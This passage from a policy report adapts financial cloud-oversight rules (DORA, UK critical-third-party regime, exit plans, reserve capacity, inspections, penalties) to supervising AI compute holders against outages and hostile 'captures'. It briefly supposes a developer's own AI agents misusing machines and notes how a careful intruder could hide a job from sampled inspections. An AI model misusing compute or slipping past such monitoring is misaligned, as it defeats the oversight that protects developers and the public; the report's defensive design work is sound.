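| Large unexplained workload | 1,000 chip-days that the holder cannot match to an approved user and job | 24 hours | Nobody until the holder or regulator has investigated |

A chip-day is one H100-equivalent working for a day, so 1,000 chips reach the last threshold in a day and 24,000 chips reach it in an hour. The holder should add up all the jobs that one account controls, or an intruder could stay below the limit by splitting the work. Staff can usually measure chip use and match it to a contract without reading a tenant's data. Verifying the identity of the customer named in the contract requires separate checks.

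The deadlines have to be short because a large cluster works fast. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its best, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. The time to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations on n chips is then:

t = 10^25 / (n × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds

With 100,000 chips this comes to 250,000 seconds, or a little under three days, so the reporting deadlines of five days under the code and fifteen under SB 53 would both be too long. Under the proposed rule, the job would pass 1,000 chip-days after about 15 minutes, and the regulator would know a day later, when the run was about a third complete. With 1,000 chips the same run takes more than nine months, which leaves plenty of time to investigate. A thief who copies finished weights needs no training run, so the deadline for reporting stolen weights should not depend on the size of the job.

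Later reports could follow DORA's pattern, with a fuller account after 72 hours and a root cause within a month. But the deadline for the first notice should run from the moment staff become aware of the incident. DORA's four-hour deadline starts only when the firm has classified the incident, and a cautious legal department can take a long time to do that.

The British rule that customers be told at once makes sense in an outage, when they need to switch to an alternative, but it could do harm during a capture. The intruder might be a tenant or be reading a tenant's email, and a warning would give it time to hide or copy more. The regulator should therefore be able to delay the notice to tenants for a few days, except to a developer whose weights are at risk, which needs to know immediately to protect its other copies. Developers should likewise have to tell the owner if they suspect that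 somebody, or one of their own AI agents, is misusing the machines.

All incident reports should go to one office with staff on duty day and night, which then informs everyone else. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar single entry point for reports under DORA, NIS2 and several other existing laws. The holder should be able to make the first call from outside its own network, because an intruder who controls its administrative tools may also control its email. At least two people in different teams should have the authority to report, in case one of them is a malicious insider.

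The regulator should receive few enough false alarms for a small team to handle. Unexplained workloads are the most likely source. If twenty holders each ran 1,000 large jobs a month and could not immediately explain 0.5% of them, that would be 100 alerts a month. Most would be clerical errors, such as an expired project code, which the holder could clear up within the 24 hours. If holders resolved 95% of the alerts, five a month would reach the regulator. The other three kinds of event should be much rarer.

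Companies may also prefer not to look very hard for incidents, because the reporting deadline starts only once they are aware of one. In finance, banks' reports partly correct for this, since a supplier cannot easily hide an outage from forty customers. But nobody outside the company would notice a hidden job on idle chips. The regulator could instead arrange with one or two senior people at the company to run a harmless job under a false account and see whether a report arrives within the day.

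## Exit plans and spare capacity

The EU and UK financial regimes both expect banks to plan for moving their work elsewhere if a cloud provider fails or stops serving them. The EU imposes this duty on the bank and through its contract with the provider, while the UK also requires the provider to plan for the end of its own services. These plans work only if another provider has enough spare capacity. A bank can usually find that capacity, but an AI developer that suddenly needed a quarter of the world's chips could not.

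### Who has to plan

The EU's DORA requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving clients a worse service. It must identify alternatives, which can include taking the work in-house, and write a plan for moving the service and the data. It must also test the plan and review it periodically, and large firms are expected to do more of this than small ones.

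Before signing a contract for a critical function, a firm must assess its concentration risk. It considers whether the provider would be hard to replace, and whether the firm already has contracts with the same provider or a closely connected one. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as splitting the work between providers, and consider what would happen to its data if the provider went bankrupt. The firm may still decide that the concentration is worth the risk.

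The contract must let the firm leave in four situations: a significant breach by the provider, a change that could affect the service, proven weaknesses in how the provider manages technology risk, and an arrangement that prevents the authorities from supervising the firm effectively. It must also guarantee the return of the firm's data in an accessible format. For critical functions, it must require the provider to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves. DORA requires this period to be "adequate" and leaves its length to the parties.

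A right to end contracts over proven weaknesses could be useful for compute. An AI developer could leave a compute holder over poorly protected administrator passwords, before anyone steals one. But the developer would need evidence, which usually only the holder or a regulator would have.

British banks have similar duties, including planning for a "stressed exit", a sudden departure after a provider has failed. Under the FCA's *CTPS 4.9 Requirement 8*, a critical third party must also have arrangements to end any of its systemic services in an orderly way, whatever the reason, and to return customers' data and other assets. Guidance from the Bank of England (2024) lists possible reasons, including a takeover, insolvency, political problems and an incident from which the provider cannot recover. The provider should write plans for these cases and share them with its customers, who can use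 them in their own exit plans. It should also give customers reasonable support during the move and put no undue barriers in their way.

These duties do not require the provider to hand over its own technology beyond what is needed for an orderly exit, or to decrypt data when only the customer has the keys. The duties continue if the provider becomes insolvent, but the insolvency practitioner can ask the regulators to waive them. The regulators therefore expect providers to prepare while they are still solvent.

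The British approach is better because the provider knows things its customers do not, such as how many of them would be leaving at the same time. But neither regime assesses the exit plans together. If forty banks plan to move to the same second provider, each plan may be sound on its own but impossible to carry out if all forty banks move at once. The UK guidance covers capacity at a provider's own backup sites but not at its rivals.

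### What a credible plan contains

Suppose a bank runs its fraud checks at one cloud provider, where it also stores 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) of past transactions. Its exit plan should begin with a trigger, such as a notice of termination or two missed recovery deadlines in a year, and name the person who then gives the order to leave. Without a trigger, managers will be tempted to wait, because leaving is expensive and service might improve the next month.

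The plan also needs a second provider with which the bank already has a contract and a working account, and the bank should know which programs it would have to rewrite to switch. Rewriting them can be a lot of work. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes how each large provider sells hundreds of products, many of them similar to its rivals' but with different programming languages and technical interfaces.

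Copying the data takes time too. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, the bank would need:

(2 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits) / 10^10 bits a second = 1.6 million seconds

Copying the data would take about 18.5 days. A connection ten times faster would cut that to under two days, but the bank would have to install it before the emergency. The bank could also keep an up-to-date copy at the second provider and pay for the storage twice.

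In a rehearsal, the bank would run a real day's transactions through the second system and compare the results with those of the first. A tabletop discussion is cheaper, but it won't reveal, for example, that a program lacks permission to open a file.

Suppose the bank allows one month for setup, four for rewriting programs, one for copying and checking the data, and two for running both systems side by side. The exit takes eight months. If the contract provides a six-month transition period, the bank is two months short and should renegotiate before it has to leave.

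The transition period is useful when the provider is still operating. After a fire or a bankruptcy, the provider may have no service left to offer, and an eight-month plan does not help a bank that has to check payments today. For a sudden failure, the bank needs either a second system already running or a simpler fallback, such as holding every large payment until staff have checked it.

### A payments service on several clouds

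Form3, the payments company on the UK list, has taken the first of these approaches, with a multi-cloud design that Wraight described as "active-active". Each cloud handles live payments, so if one fails, Form3 can send new payments through the others. Every part of the system is in daily use, so there is no separate backup that might turn out not to work.

The hard part of such a design is making sure that no payment is lost or sent twice. Engineers often do this by confirming a payment only after most of the clouds have recorded it. With three clouds, each confirmed payment is then recorded in at least two, so any one cloud can fail without a confirmed payment being lost. Two clouds are not enough because, if the connection between them breaks, the software in each cannot tell whether the other cloud or the connection has failed, and both might send the same payment.

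Payments suit this method because the records are small. A hypothetical service handling 10 million payments a day, with 5 kilobytes of data for each, would produce 50 gigabytes a day. That is an average of about 4.6 megabits a second, roughly the rate of one high-definition video stream. Each cloud also needs spare capacity. If three equal clouds share the work, each can be at most two-thirds full so that the other two can carry everything if one fails.

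Form3 is still a single point of failure in one respect, because its own software presumably runs in every cloud and a bad update could stop it everywhere. Using it reduces banks' exposure to any one cloud provider but increases their exposure to Form3. So far, the evidence that the design works is mostly the company's own description, since its first scenario tests under the UK regime are not due until late 2027.

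Few companies go this far. According to Ramzanali, multi-cloud arrangements can cover many of the providers' core services but are far from comprehensive.

### Laws that make switching easier

The EU has also tried to make switching easier for cloud customers outside finance. Under its Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applicable since September 2025, providers can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can extend this period once. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out.

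The Data Act removes a cost, but the bank in the example would still have to rewrite its programs. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest digital platforms, might deal with some of the other obstacles. In June 2026, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) announced the European Commission's preliminary view that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should be subject to the Act as "gatekeepers", although neither meets its numerical thresholds. The Commission pointed to their entrenched customer bases and the high cost of switching. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become decisive when customers choose a cloud, and that the two companies seemed to keep much of the new demand for themselves.

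If the Commission confirms this view, the companies will have six months to comply. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would have to both let customers move their data and make their clouds work with rival services, or face fines of up to 10% of global sales for a breach and 20% for repeated breaches. It cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to decide in November but that the date could slip. The Commission does not appear to have announced a final decision by early December.

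The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* proposes applying the Act's ban on tying products to identity and access management systems, the software that controls who can log in and what they can do. This would help with exits, because a customer whose staff accounts exist only in one provider's system has to recreate them elsewhere before anybody can work.

Amazon objects that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. An issue brief by ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, makes a similar argument and adds that the UK's competition authority examined the same two companies and preferred voluntary commitments. The objection is fairly strong on moving data, which the Data Act already covers, and weaker on tying. But even if both laws worked perfectly, they would only give customers the right to leave, and neither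 requires any provider to have capacity for customers who switch. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, is also not part of the gatekeeper case.

### How much room the others have

Suppose five holders own all the world's frontier compute, 100 units in total, and each is using 90% of its chips. The holder with 30 units then fails.

| Holder's capacity | In use at 90% | Spare at 90% | In use at 70% | Spare at 70% |
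|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 3 | 21 | 9 |
| 25 | 22.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 15 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The failed holder was doing 27 units of work (90% of its 30-unit capacity). The other four own 70 units and are using 63, so they can take on 7 units of that work but not the remaining 20.

To absorb all the work, the holders would have to run at a lower level of use, u. The failed holder's work is then 30u, and the spare room at the others is 70(1 − u). The work fits if:

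30u ≤ 70(1 − u)

30u + 70u ≤ 70

u ≤ 0.7

Every holder would therefore have to run at 70% or less. At 70%, the largest holder would be doing 21 units of work, and the others would have 21 units free. In general, the highest safe level of use is 1 − s, where s is the largest holder's share of capacity. At 90%, the five holders could absorb the failure of only the smallest, whose 9 units of work would fill all the spare capacity at the other four.

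Running at 70% would leave 30 of every 100 units idle instead of 10, and the same chips would do 22% less work. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI is close to $1 trillion a year, so the extra 20 idle units would represent roughly $200 billion a year. No holder would choose this by itself, because it would give up income to protect its rivals' customers. A regulator could force them all to, but most of the protected work would be training, experiments and advertising, which can wait.

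### Making room for essential uses

A small reserve is much easier to justify. Suppose 5 of the failed holder's 27 units were doing work that cannot wait, such as watching hospital networks for intruders. That work could move to the 7 spare units, leaving 2 free.

The essential work only just fits, because the spare units are scattered across the four remaining holders, which have 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 units free. The two with the most room have only 4.5 between them, so the work must be split among at least three holders. Network monitoring can be split up like this, unlike a training run. The spare capacity also shrinks at busy times. If the four holders were running at 95% that day, they would have 3.5 units free, which is too few.

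The reserve could also consist of chips running work that can be paused. Even if the four holders had no idle chips, pausing 5 of their 70 units of work, about 7%, would free enough room. Cloud companies already sell interruptible capacity at a discount, so customers who accept a pause could pay less. The rule would have to include holders that use all their chips themselves. If the 25-unit holder were one of these and refused to take part, the others would have only 4.5 spare units.

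A shared fault could stop two holders at once, and the spare capacity would then be too small even for essential work. If the 30-unit and 25-unit holders both fail, and the same proportion of work is essential at each, about 9.2 units of essential work would have to move. The other three holders have 4.5 units free, so they would have to pause 4.7 units of their own work, or about 12% of what they were running.

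An emergency reserve would also help after a capture. Operators might hesitate to cut the power to a compromised region if hospitals depended on it, and the delay would help the intruder. They could act sooner if the hospitals' work could restart on the reserve. Customers should restart from copies they already keep elsewhere, because files copied out of a captured system might contain the intruder's programs. The clause obliging the holder to keep serving customers during a transition, which makes sense when a contract ends, would need an exception for when an intruder controls the machines.

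### Who would decide priority

Neither financial regime sets an order of priority for scarce cloud capacity. Letting the companies that hold the capacity decide would be quickest. But according to Ramzanali, the parent companies of the largest cloud providers are at once suppliers, competitors, customers and investors of their own cloud customers. A company could easily judge its own AI laboratory's work, or that of a developer it had invested in, to be the most urgent. An auction would be fairer between companies, but an advertising business could outbid a hospital.

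A regulator would have less of a conflict of interest, but it could not hear applications during an emergency because some services can tolerate only a few minutes of interruption. It would have to draw up the list beforehand and let the holders carry it out. Electricity companies do much the same when power is short, disconnecting some districts first and trying to keep hospitals supplied.

The regulator could choose uses for the list by asking how soon serious harm would begin and whether people could do the work by hand in the meantime. Monitoring a hospital's network would qualify. Software that monitors AI agents would qualify only if the operator could not safely pause the agents.

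Many organisations would claim to be essential. If applicants asked for 15 units and the reserve was 5, the regulator would have to refuse two-thirds of the capacity requested, and a defence ministry alone might ask for most of the reserve. Legislators should therefore set the categories and a limit for each, leaving the regulator to assess applications. Successful applicants could pay a yearly fee, which the government would cover for public services, and lose their place if they failed to rehearse the move. The fee should discourage companies from asking for more than they need.

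### Different chips, heavy data and long contracts

If 2 of the 5 essential units use programs written for a chip that only the failed holder has, those units cannot immediately use idle chips of another type. The user could prepare a version for another type of chip in advance, but would have to test both versions after every change. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can also change a model's answers slightly, so the tests should check that the second version catches the same break-ins as the first.

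Using the same chips at both holders avoids this work, but a defect in the chips or the software that controls them could stop both the main system and the backup. Two chip designs are probably worth the expense only for essential uses.

Data volume is a smaller obstacle to moving a finished model than to moving a training run. A connection of 100 gigabits a second would copy a model with 2 terabytes of weights in 160 seconds, but would take about 46 days to copy 50 petabytes of training data. Essential models should still be stored with the second holder in advance, since the connection might fail at the same time as the first holder.

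Long contracts make it harder both to leave one provider and to find capacity at another. Ramzanali describes private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount with one provider. These customers have little reason to pay for a second provider. The holder receiving the work may have already booked its chips to other tenants for years, and those tenants have no obligation to pause.

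The regulator could phase in the right to pause as contracts come up for renewal. The Bank of England already tells critical third parties to bring contracts with their essential suppliers into line with the rules at the first suitable renewal after designation. If the four remaining holders had sold all 70 of their units on five-year contracts with evenly spread expiry dates, the right to pause would cover 14 units after one year. That would guarantee a place for the 5 essential units if at least 5 of those 14 were doing work that could wait.

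## Inspection and sanctions

Supervisors can request documents from a critical third party and visit its premises to compare its plans and tests with what its staff actually do. It is harder to make a large provider fix the problems they find. DORA's financial penalties apply to a provider that obstructs the overseers but not to one that rejects their advice, and the UK regulators cannot fine a provider at all. The strongest sanction in both regimes is to cut the provider off from its financial customers, so a compute supervisor could not use it against a company that has no customers for its compute.

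### A year under DORA

The European Banking Authority is Lead Overseer for all 19 providers on the EU's list, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). In practice, the three authorities have pooled their staff. Each provider has its own joint examination team, with staff from the three authorities and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's customers. Officials who oversee the provider under NIS2 can also join.

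The overseers begin each year by assessing the risks a provider faces and its controls against them. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Guide on oversight activities* (2025), their evidence includes earlier examinations, incident reports and what national supervisors have learned from banks. They then write a plan for each provider and send it to the provider, which can object by showing how the work would affect its customers outside finance.

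During the year the team meets the provider's managers and collects regular reports, such as organisation charts, technology budgets and the results of security tests. It can also request information when something unexpected happens. The provider can choose whether to answer a "simple" request, but any answer must not be misleading. It must answer a request made by formal decision, and a late or incomplete answer can lead to a penalty.

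To examine a provider more closely, the overseers open an investigation or an inspection. Investigators can copy records, summon the provider's representatives and ask for telephone and data traffic records, but they can interview other people only if those people consent. Inspectors can also enter the provider's buildings, seal rooms and records, and examine the systems behind its services to financial firms. They normally give notice, but they can arrive unannounced if notice would make the inspection ineffective.

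Suppose inspectors spend March at a provider and find that far too many engineers have administrator passwords.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The inspection ends |
| 31 May | The Lead Overseer sends a draft recommendation, and the provider has 30 days to describe the effect on customers outside finance |
| 30 June | Last day to adopt the recommendation, three months after the inspection |
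| 29 August | Last day for the provider to accept it or explain its refusal, 60 days later |
| 28 February | End of a six-month period for the repair |

The repair could therefore come eleven months after the inspectors left, and the overseers can allow up to two years for complicated work. The provider hears the main findings at a closing meeting, so a careful one would start sooner. If the provider accepts the recommendation, the overseers ask for a repair plan and progress reports, which they use in the next year's risk assessment.

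Eleven months is tolerable for a weakness that makes an outage slightly more likely, but a compute supervisor would need a much faster procedure for weaknesses that let an intruder take control of the machines.

Inspectors at a compute holder would also have to look beyond the systems that serve banks. They could pick 300 recent jobs at random and ask the holder to trace each one to an approved user. If 1% of all jobs were unauthorised, the chance of finding at least one would be:

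1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Inspections are a good way to find careless controls, but if a careful intruder hid a single job among 10,000, a sample of 300 would include it only 3% of the time.

### Penalties for obstruction

Under DORA's text, reprinted in Advisera's *Article 35*, a provider can incur fines called periodic penalty payments by withholding information, resisting an investigation or inspection, or failing to report what it has done about a recommendation. The Lead Overseer must first give the provider at least 30 days to comply and hear its side. It then charges up to 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the previous business year for each day until the provider complies, for at most six months.

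For a provider with a yearly turnover of €100 billion, the most it could pay is:

€100 billion / 365 × 1% ≈ €2.74 million a day

€2.74 million × 182 days ≈ €0.5 billion

For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, penalty payments under Article 35 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act could total €500 million over six months, or half a percent of turnover. Under the Digital Markets Act, the same company could face a fine of €10 billion, twenty times as much. If the company still refused to comply after six months, the payments would stop, and Article 35 has no provision on whether the Lead Overseer could restart them by making a new request.

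The total penalty also depends on which company's turnover is used. The authorities designate the parent company where applicable, but the EU's list includes some European subsidiaries (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). A subsidiary with a turnover of €20 billion would pay at most about €0.1 billion if the penalty were calculated on its own turnover.

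The publicity might hurt a large cloud provider more than the penalty payments. The Lead Overseer normally has to announce every penalty, and banks would want to know why their supplier was keeping inspectors out. The penalty is probably large enough to make a provider hand over documents and let inspectors in.

### When a provider refuses a recommendation

Recommendations are not binding, and a provider that rejects one pays no penalty. They can cover matters such as encryption, patching (installing repairs for known software flaws), contract terms that create single points of failure, and the use of some subcontractors outside the EU. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The Lead Overseer could recommend a faster patching schedule, but the company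 could decline.

If the provider does not answer within 60 days, or its reasons are weak, the overseers can publish its name and the nature of the problem. National authorities can warn the banks that use it. As a last resort, they can require a bank to suspend or end its use of the service. They give this order to the bank because they do not supervise the provider.

Publicity puts pressure on a provider that wants to keep its customers' trust, but if the problem is badly protected administrator accounts, an announcement would also help attackers find them. A compute supervisor could announce that a holder had refused a recommendation, but not disclose what the recommendation was about until the holder had fixed the problem.

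### What the UK regulators can do

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, British regulators can make rules for critical third parties and issue binding directions to do or stop doing something. They can also demand information, appoint investigators and order a review by an outside expert. If a provider breaks a rule or ignores a direction, they can censure it publicly, set conditions on its services to financial firms, or bar it from providing them, but the Act does not let them fine it.

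In the patching example, the UK regulators could order the company to install repairs within a week. If it ignored the order, they would have to choose between a public statement, which might not be enough, and restrictions that could hurt its customers. A fine would be a useful step between the two. The UK regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring a binding order, and the EU cannot use its fines to enforce its recommendations. A compute regime should have both binding orders and fines to enforce them.

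### Practice so far

In 2025 the EU authorities drafted plans for each provider and set up the examination teams. They intended 2026 to be the first complete oversight cycle, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Programma di lavoro ESAs 2026* (2025). IBM, one of the 19 providers, told readers to expect reviews of contracts across providers and on-site inspections of high-risk areas. By July 2026 the authorities had taken no enforcement action against a designated provider, according to the law firm PwC Legal (2026). The firm expects the real test to come when recommendations force financial firms to rewrite their contracts.

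The lack of enforcement is weak evidence of how well the providers are doing. The overseers keep recommendations confidential, so outsiders may learn of one only if a provider refuses it. An inspection that ended in October 2026 might not lead to a recommendation until January 2027.

From 2026, the Lead Overseer in the EU charges providers turnover-based fees that cover the full cost of its oversight. The UK regulators have not yet settled how to charge. On 24 November 2026 they asked for views on the principles, the fee model and which measure of provider size to use, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Responses are due by 19 January 2027. The regulators also asked providers that are designated, or expect to be, for data on their income from systemic services.

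Income from services would be a poor basis for charging compute holders. In the earlier example, lawful companies own 90 units of compute and rent out 60 of them. Holder A rents out all its 25 units, and Holder B uses all its 30 itself. Suppose supervision costs £36 million a year and every rented unit earns the same. If fees were based on rental income, Holder A would pay £15 million and Holder B nothing. If they were based on capacity, Holder A would pay £10 million and Holder B £12 million, which is fairer because Holder B's machines need at least as much supervision.

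*UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Muvija M and Young, 2026) reports that the British and EU authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate in overseeing technology companies that both sides consider critical. A person familiar with the Bank of England's thinking told the reporters that it could take effect even though the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. The EU authorities need an arrangement with the foreign authority before they can inspect a provider's premises outside the EU, so the agreement should help them inspect LSEG, a British company on their list. It should also spare companies on both lists some duplicate questions. But neither side can give the other power over a company's American headquarters.

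### A supplier that banks cannot replace

Authorities put suppliers on these lists partly because they are hard to replace, which also makes them hard to cut off. Suppose forty banks depend on a provider that refuses to fix a weakness. The weakness adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an outage that would cost the banks €5 billion in total, an expected loss of €100 million a year. If leaving would cost each bank €50 million, ordering all forty to leave would cost €2 billion. The order would be worthwhile only if the weakness would otherwise last at least 20 years. The provider can work this out too, so it has less reason to fear such an order.

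The order would also be slow to carry out. The bank in the earlier exit example needed eight months to leave, and forty banks leaving together would probably need longer. A sudden suspension would cause the disruption the regime exists to prevent.

A narrower order, which forbids banks to start new projects with the provider but leaves existing services alone, is more believable. It would cost the banks little and the provider a lot, at least if the provider was still growing. UK regulators could try to do this by placing conditions on the provider's services.

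Better exit plans would also make the threat more believable. The European Central Bank has recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers and arrange fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. If each bank in the example had a fallback ready and could leave for €2 million, the order would cost €80 million, less than a year's expected loss. Supervisors therefore have a reason to press for exit plans even if no bank ever uses one.

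### Decisions made in the United States

DORA requires a critical provider from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary in the EU within 12 months of designation. Otherwise, financial firms may no longer use the provider. The authorities expect the subsidiary to have enough qualified staff, office space for inspections, and managers with the authority to commit the company. It must also be able to obtain the information the authorities request and have access to money for the fees.

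This gives overseers someone to talk to and premises to inspect, but the people who design the software and decide who may control it can be in another country. The fault that stopped British banking services in October 2025 was in Virginia. Clancy and Pielichata reported in January 2026 that risk managers were questioning how far the EU's list applied in the United States, and that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

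EU overseers can inspect premises outside the EU only if they cannot do their job by working with the provider's EU subsidiary or inspecting sites in the EU. The inspection must be necessary and must concern services to EU financial firms. The provider must consent, and the foreign authority must not object. Even then, the overseers have fewer powers than they do inside the EU. If they cannot inspect, they work from the documents they have and take the missing inspection into account in their recommendations, which the provider can reject.

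The provider's consent is easier to get than it looks, because refusing would annoy the authorities in a large market. An objection from the foreign government is a bigger obstacle, since the provider could not withdraw it. The subsidiary would also be of little use if the US government made its American parent cut off a European customer.

For compute, a supervisor mainly needs to know whether the subsidiary's staff can control the machines in their own region. It could ask them to block every administrator account outside Europe for an hour, without help from headquarters, and see whether the services kept running. Staff who passed this test could also isolate the region if an intruder took over the company's central tools. To do so, they would need their own log-in system and engineers on duty at all hours.

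### Leverage over a holder with no customers

Financial authorities can put pressure on a cloud provider because they already supervise the banks that buy from it. Holder B has no customers, so a compute supervisor would need other means. But Holder B is easier to sanction in one respect, because no bank or hospital goes offline if its machines stop.

Fines are the obvious first sanction, but DORA's formula would work badly for AI compute. Suppose a laboratory with a turnover of $1 billion runs 100,000 chips for its own research. Under DORA's formula, a penalty of 1% of average daily turnover would be about $27,000 a day. Based on the estimates of power use and revenue in earlier sections, renting out those chips would bring in about $7.4 million a day. The laboratory might treat a penalty of less than half a percent of that amount as a minor expense. A penalty of 10% of the chips' rental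 value would be $740,000 a day, and it would grow with the cluster even if the laboratory sold nothing.

Another option is to limit growth. A holder that broke the rules could keep its machines, so its existing users would lose nothing, but it could add no more until it complied. A six-month freeze would leave a company growing as fast as OpenAI did in 2025 with half the compute it had planned on.

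A freeze would also weaken the defenders a little. In the earlier example, lawful holders have 90 units of compute and a hostile actor has 10. Now everyone's compute doubles in six months.

| What the supervisor does to the 30-unit holder | Defenders after six months | Hostile actor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 180 | 20 | 9 to 1 |
| Freezes its growth | 150 | 20 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Shuts it down | 120 | 20 | 6 to 1 |

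The loss from a freeze would be smaller if other lawful companies bought the chips that the frozen holder could not, and larger if the hostile actor got them.

The supervisor could enforce a freeze by instructing the holder's suppliers, much as financial authorities instruct a provider's customers. A law could forbid chip companies to deliver large orders to a holder that had ignored a binding instruction, and forbid cloud companies to rent to it. A rule covering Nvidia alone would affect most of the largest American holders. To affect Google as much, the law would also have to cover the factories that make Google's own chips. Electricity companies could also refuse new connections, though a holder could still put newer chips in its existing buildings.

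A freeze would not deter a holder that already had all the compute it wanted. The supervisor should be able to order a pause in such a holder's own research and training, and go to court if the holder refused. Urgent work could continue. A pause would be a severe penalty for a commercial laboratory competing with rivals, so a court should be able to review the order within days. The law could also make named managers personally liable for disobeying an order or lying to inspectors, which might worry them more than a fine on the company.

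Penalties would not stop a capture already under way. DORA gives a provider at least 30 days before penalty payments begin, while an intruder with 100,000 chips could complete a very large training run in three days. The supervisor would need the power to order a holder to isolate a region within minutes, and the holder's staff would need permission to do so on their own judgement, without fear that customers would sue.

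The power to order a shutdown could be misused. Somebody who impersonated the supervisor or stole its passwords could order every large holder to shut down at once, leaving hospitals and power companies without the AI models that monitor their networks. The supervisor should therefore not be able to shut systems down directly. It should telephone two named people at the holder, who would call back on a number they already had before acting. An order to more than one holder should need a second official's approval, unless there was good evidence that the same intruder had reached them all.

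## Whether designation reduces concentration or entrenches it

The harm a large supplier can do depends on how often it fails and on how many customers rely on it. The EU and UK regimes mostly try to make failures rarer and shorter, through tests, inspections and recovery plans. They make banks think about concentration before signing a contract, but they do not charge a supplier for its size, and the EU's turnover-based fees only cover the cost of oversight. If designation attracts customers, it could make each designated supplier safer while making the financial system more dependent on it.

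Suppose a provider serves 30% of banks and has a 2% chance of a serious outage each year. Designation halves that chance but also brings in new customers, so the provider's share rises to 40%. If the harm from an outage is proportional to the share, expected harm still falls by a third:

2% × 30 = 0.6

1% × 40 = 0.4

But harm may grow faster than the provider's share, because fewer banks are left to stand in for those affected. If harm grows with the square of the share, expected harm falls from 18 to 16, but it would rise if the share went above about 42%.

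The result is worse when the risk is capture of AI compute, because duties written for outages may not reduce the chance of a capture at all. In the earlier example, a hostile actor with 10 units captured a 30-unit holder, which left the defenders ahead by only 1.5 to 1. If the holder had grown to 40 units by taking business from other lawful companies, the same capture would leave each side with 50 units.

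### How bank rules charge for importance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has published a list of global systemically important banks every year since 2011, and the banks on it must hold extra capital. The 2026 list, published on 25 November, sorts 29 banks into groups called buckets, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026), a Chinese business news report from 第一财经.

| Bucket | Extra capital | Banks in 2026 |
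|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

The percentages apply to a bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets that moves from bucket 2 to bucket 3 needs another $5 billion from its shareholders. It can still invest that money, but shareholders expect a higher return than lenders do. If the difference is 8 percentage points, the move costs the bank $400 million a year.

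The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American version of the rules, describes how banks are scored. The score covers five equally weighted categories: size, links with other financial firms, substitutability, complexity and cross-border business. For each measure, the bank divides its figure by the world total, then multiplies by the weight and by 10,000. A bank with 130 points or more joins the list, and the 2.5% charge applies from 430 to 529 points. JPMorgan's average share of the world totals is therefore very roughly 5%. On a scale that measured only AI compute, Google's quarter of the world total would score 2,500 points.

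The charge does not stop banks from growing. The FSB (2025) announced that Bank of America and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China had moved up a bucket and Deutsche Bank had moved down, mostly because the complexity of their business had changed. In 2026 BNP Paribas moved up and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down, and no bank joined or left the list. The full-point jump to the empty top bucket may be holding JPMorgan back, but nobody can observe how large the bank would be without the charge.

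Charges like this are also open to lobbying. In March 2026 American regulators proposed a package that, together with other recent and planned changes, would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by about 4.8%, according to the law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

### Four American companies that left the list

The United States also tried to supervise large financial companies that were not banks. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, made up of the heads of the main financial regulators. If a company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability, the council could designate it for supervision by the Federal Reserve, with stricter rules on capital and risk. The council designated four companies, but none was still designated by late 2018.

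| Company | Designated | Freed | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | 8 July 2013 | 28 June 2016 | Sold more than half its assets |
| AIG | 2013 | 29 September 2017 | Shrank by about 10% |
| MetLife | 2014 | Court ruling in March 2016, appeal dropped in January 2018 | Sued, and also shrank by nearly 20% |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | 16 October 2018 | Grew, and the council changed its mind |

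GE Capital, General Electric's finance arm, is the best example of a company shrinking after designation. In 2013 it was the largest borrower in the American market for commercial paper, short-term loans that companies raise from investors, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) feared that those investors might all withdraw at once. The council's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) reports that GE Capital had since moved away from short-term funding and no longer lent to consumers or small businesses. GE may also have had commercial reasons to sell parts of GE Capital, so designation may explain only part of the change.

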